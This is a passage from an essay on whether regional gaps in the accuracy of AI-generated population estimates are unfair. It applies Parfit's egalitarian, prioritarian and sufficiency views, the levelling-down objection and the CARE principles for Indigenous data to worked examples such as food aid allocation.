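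The history behind a gap can make it more serious. Lazar and Stone think a gap is less unjust if it has an innocent statistical cause, and more unjust if it comes from training on data from an unjust past. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) considers the idea that people have a stronger duty to reduce a gap that comes from injustice than one that comes from, say, differences in lifestyle. The paper accepts that gaps often reflect structural injustice, but argues that a principle about accuracy can't explain why predicting where crimes will happen seems more objectionable than detecting crimes already under way, when police use both in the same unjust society. So a model can be wrong to use even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

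A gap may also be unfair even if no past injustice caused it. GPT-5.4 misjudged several opinions in Singapore, a rich country. If its developer could easily correct these errors and people were relying on the estimates, Singaporeans would have some grounds for complaint whatever the cause. If an error follows from past injustice but nobody can reduce it, the complaint is against the people who caused the injustice, not the developer.

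The strongest version of the argument is therefore that a regional gap in accuracy is unfair only if it is avoidable, and that past injustice makes an avoidable gap worse. Anyone making this argument must still say how much other people should give up to reduce the gap, and theories of fair distribution disagree about this.

### Equality, priority, sufficiency and procedure

Parfit discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel about a family with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The disabled child could get special treatment in the city, but the healthy child would do much better in the suburbs. Parfit assigns rough numbers to how well off each child would be.

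| Choice | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A developer faces a similar choice if better estimates, and the policies based on them, could improve life either a lot in a rich country or a little in a poor one.

Utilitarians, who care only about the total benefit, would choose the suburb. Egalitarians have a reason to choose the city, because the difference between the children is 10 points there and 16 in the suburb. Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing, such as denying someone a fair share.

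On the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The second child gains 1 point in the city and the first gains 5 in the suburb, so the city is better on this view only if a point for the second child counts more than five times as much as a point for the first.

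The related maximin rule, which people associate with Rawls, ranks options only by their worst-off position. It favours the city because 10 is more than 9, and it would still do so if the first child's level there were 10 instead of 20. Rawls developed the idea for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to a model's errors is an analogy.

According to Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency, each person should have enough, but people need not have equal amounts. The doctrine favours the city if 10 points are enough, but gives no reason to prefer either place if 8 are enough.

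A fair procedure can matter apart from its result. For example, when a good cannot be divided, a lottery may be the fairest way to decide who gets it. A developer could aim to apply the same rule to every country, but people can disagree about which rule is fair. Nigeria has more than a thousand times as many people as Seychelles, so equal spending per country is very different from equal spending per person.

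All these views except fair procedure concern how well people's lives go. An error of two points in estimated life satisfaction doesn't make anyone two points less satisfied. These views therefore can't support a rule about errors without evidence of how the errors affect people.

Sufficiency is the easiest of them to apply to accuracy, because the decision an estimate informs often determines how accurate it has to be. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) argues that Frankfurt's original arguments have critical problems. But a health ministry doesn't have to accept the doctrine to work out how large an error it can tolerate in its vaccine order.

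### Levelling down

Making the better-off worse off can create equality. Parfit imagines a disaster that destroys all of richer people's extra resources and helps nobody. Telic egalitarians have to call this an improvement in one respect, because the inequality is gone. According to the Levelling Down Objection, nothing about the change is good.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that enforcing many statistical fairness rules can make results worse for the better-served group without helping the others. Researchers usually measure fairness as a gap between groups, then adjust the model to close the gap while keeping as much overall accuracy as possible. In cancer screening, that adjustment could mean missing more cancers in one group just to match the number missed in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this approach "strict egalitarianism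 by default" because researchers rarely choose or defend it explicitly.

They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. They demonstrated this with a standard dataset of American incomes, on which an unadjusted model made positive predictions for women much less often than for men. The usual method of equalizing the rates raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Setting a minimum standard raised the women's rate to the men's original level without changing the men's, but it reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did.

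This solution applies only partly to population estimates. A developer can produce more positive predictions by lowering a cut-off, but can't give a model knowledge about Chad that way. Still, a maximum permitted error for every region is a better target than equal error, because a developer can't meet it by making the estimates for Norway worse.

#### Egalitarian replies

Most egalitarians value things besides equality, so they can agree that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderates" if they always think a loss of equality is worth accepting when the change benefits some people and harms nobody. But even moderates have to say that levelling down is better in one respect. Parfit (2012) argues that we should reject a theory that is implausible about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts seem right.

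In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect. He rejects the assumption that one situation can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Suppose that the worst murderers fare better than saints in one afterlife, the saints fare better than the murderers in another, and nobody is worse off in the first than in the second. Many people would still find something bad about the first. Temkin thinks undeserved inequality can likewise be bad without being worse for anyone, because it is unfair.

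*Inequality, injustice and levelling down* (2008) replies differently, by defending a version of the principle of equality under which it is better for everyone to be better off than for everyone to be worse off. This version doesn't imply levelling down. Deontic egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding that worse-off people have a claim to be made better off, but no claim to have others made worse off.

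These replies may defend equality as an ideal, but they don't justify making good estimates worse. Temkin is concerned with how well off people are. If a developer made its estimates for Norway less accurate, Norwegian officials could go back to their own registers, and Norwegians and Chadians would be as unequal as before.

Levelling down is easier to justify as temporary pressure. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to everyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast such cases with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. They suggest that developers could similarly delay a model, or weaken it for the groups it serves best, until it works acceptably for everyone. This could give a company a commercial reason to improve its worst estimates, but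 in the meantime people in poorly served countries could go without estimates that are better than nothing.

### Four cases

The table applies the four views to cases in which they may disagree.

| Case | Equality | Priority | Sufficiency | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a poor estimate | No objection | No objection | No objection | Objects if the developer neglected the region |
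| A poor estimate beats an old census | Usually accepts it, but may regret a wider gap | Accepts it | Accepts it, but may demand something better | Depends on how the developer divided its effort |
| A developer makes good estimates worse | Supports it only if people's lives become more equal | Objects | Objects if they are no longer good enough | Objects |
| An error brings a poor region more money | Depends on who gains and loses | Depends on how badly off they are | Depends on who ends up with enough | Objects |

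#### A poor estimate that nobody uses

A developer might publish an estimate for Chad that nobody reads. This makes nobody's life worse, so the only reason to object would be an unfair procedure, such as testing estimates only for rich countries. The model could also fail Lazar and Stone's test, which concerns performance rather than use. But they argue that an idealised example from the philosopher Brian Hedden involves no injustice partly because nothing is at stake in it. An unused estimate is probably at most a minor wrong, and its main danger is that someone will use it later.

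#### A poor estimate that beats an old census

Suppose the existing figures are 5 points off for a rich region and 10 for a poor one whose last census is out of date. A new model is 1 point off for the rich region and 8 for the poor one. Both regions get better estimates, but the gap grows from 5 points to 7.

Under a rule requiring equal errors, this would be a step backwards. If better estimates lead to better policies, the Priority View supports using the model, though it would favour one that did more for the poor region. Moderate egalitarians would also accept the model, because it harms nobody. Those whom Parfit calls strong egalitarians might not accept it if it made people's lives much more unequal.

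If officials need an error of 5 points or less, the estimate for the poor region is still inadequate. Using it may be the right decision today, but that doesn't remove the residents' claim to a proper survey. A gap in accuracy can therefore be unfair even when the model that produces it makes everyone better off.

#### Equality from worse estimates

The developer could make the errors equal by adding random noise to the rich region's estimates until they too were 8 points off. That would make those estimates worse without improving the other region's.

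Oddly, if an error of 5 points is acceptable, sufficiency rules out raising the rich region's error from 1 point to 8 but allows raising it from 1 to 4. Some other principle has to explain why deliberately wasting accuracy is wrong even when the estimates remain accurate enough.

#### An error that helps a poor region

In the earlier food aid example, 400,000 people in the north and 100,000 in the south need a package. Suppose a model is right about the south but estimates that 500,000 northerners need one. If the government has 500,000 packages and divides them by estimated need, about 17,000 people in the south go without, while the north gets about 17,000 more packages than it needs. The north is poorer, but the extra packages go to northerners who aren't in need, so this division is objectionable under the Priority View.

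The result is different if the government has only 300,000 packages.

| Estimates used | Packages for the north | Packages for the south |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| North overestimated | 250,000 | 50,000 |

The error now moves 10,000 packages from southerners in need to northerners in need. The Priority View supports this if the northerners who gain are worse off than the southerners who lose, which we can't tell from the poverty of the northern region as a whole.

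In either case, southerners can complain that officials divided the food using a false figure. The complaint is stronger if the developer knew about the error and left it in place to help the north. Lazar and Stone warn that engineers who adjust predictions to suit their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Officials who want to give the north extra help can do so openly, without a false estimate.

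### Who should reduce the gap

Lazar and Stone say that the people who design and deploy models are particularly responsible for how well those models perform for disadvantaged groups. They also think endorsing an unjust model is worse when a powerful organisation does it, so a large technology company is more at fault than a small contractor that endorses the same model.

But developers can't correct every cause of a poor estimate. The table matches some causes with the people best placed to act.

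| Cause | Who can best act |
|---|---|
| A published figure exists, but the model can't recall it | The developer, by giving the model access to official tables |
| Nobody has tested the model on similar populations | The developer, or a large user such as an aid agency |
| There is no recent survey | Governments and donors |
| Officials rely on an estimate without checking it | The officials |

A developer that can fix a regional gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily have a duty to do so. Some deontic egalitarians hold people responsible only for inequalities they produce. On this view, a developer that didn't cause the shortage of surveys in Chad would have no duty to pay for new ones. It would still be responsible for selling estimates about Chad without testing them or warning users. An official who uses an estimate to set a food budget knows more about the stakes than the developer does,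 so the official is mainly responsible for checking the estimate against local evidence.

The duties of foreign donors depend on whether claims of fairness extend across borders. On some of the egalitarian views that Parfit describes, people have such claims only against members of their own community. The Priority View has no such limit, because a Chadian's needs count just as much when the person who could help lives in another country. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the scope of equality depends on what makes inequality bad. If unequal accuracy is bad because it misdirects international aid, then fairness has to cover everyone who depends on that aid, wherever they live.

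Each party can use the others' duties as an excuse to wait, but some duties don't depend on anyone else. A developer can publish its error rates by region before any donor pays for a new survey, and an official can hold back part of a budget while checking a doubtful estimate.

### When a community refuses to share data

More data often makes estimates more accurate, but the people it describes may have good reasons to refuse its collection. Under the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019), Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent over the collection and use of data about them. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

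Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) explain in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that the principles respond to a conflict between Indigenous control of data and the movement towards open data, broad sharing and machine learning. Governments and other outside institutions hold most of the data about Indigenous peoples, including census and health records and information about their land and traditions.

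A community that refuses to share its data may still want data collected. The principles also include a right to data that help Indigenous peoples govern themselves. A community could welcome a health survey but refuse to let a company train a model on the results. It could also run the survey itself, and under the principles, people who use Indigenous data should help build the skills and infrastructure for this.

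A community's refusal to share its data changes whether a gap is unfair. If a model is inaccurate because of that refusal, and the developer could improve it only by collecting the data against the community's wishes, the developer has no acceptable way to avoid the gap. A strict rule of equal accuracy would pressure the developer to do so anyway. The developer still owes the community reasonable care, so it shouldn't present a guess about the community's members as a reliable estimate.

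A company can use silicon sampling to simulate the answers of a community that has refused a survey. Under the CARE principles, Indigenous peoples' authority to control data includes authority over how they "are represented and identified within data". This gives a community grounds to object to the simulation, though the principles were not written about simulated respondents. Better accuracy wouldn't necessarily answer the objection, because the community refused to let outsiders produce such a description at all.

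Accurate figures can also do harm. The principles reject data that stigmatise Indigenous peoples or portray them in terms of what they lack, and they require people to judge benefits and harms from the community's perspective. An estimate that exaggerates a community's poverty might bring it more money but also reinforce a stereotype, and the community could reasonably decide that the money isn't worth that harm.

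The hardest question is who can refuse on a community's behalf. The principles include both individual and collective rights to consent, but no rule for when they conflict. If leaders refused a survey on violence against women, some of the women might still want outsiders to know what it would have found. On the Priority View, these women's interests would count heavily if they were among the worst off.

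Carroll and colleagues think the principles could also guide the use of data about minorities and other distinctive communities. That wouldn't give every national government a right to refuse. For example, a government might block a survey to protect itself by hiding a famine, even though the hungry people may want to be counted.
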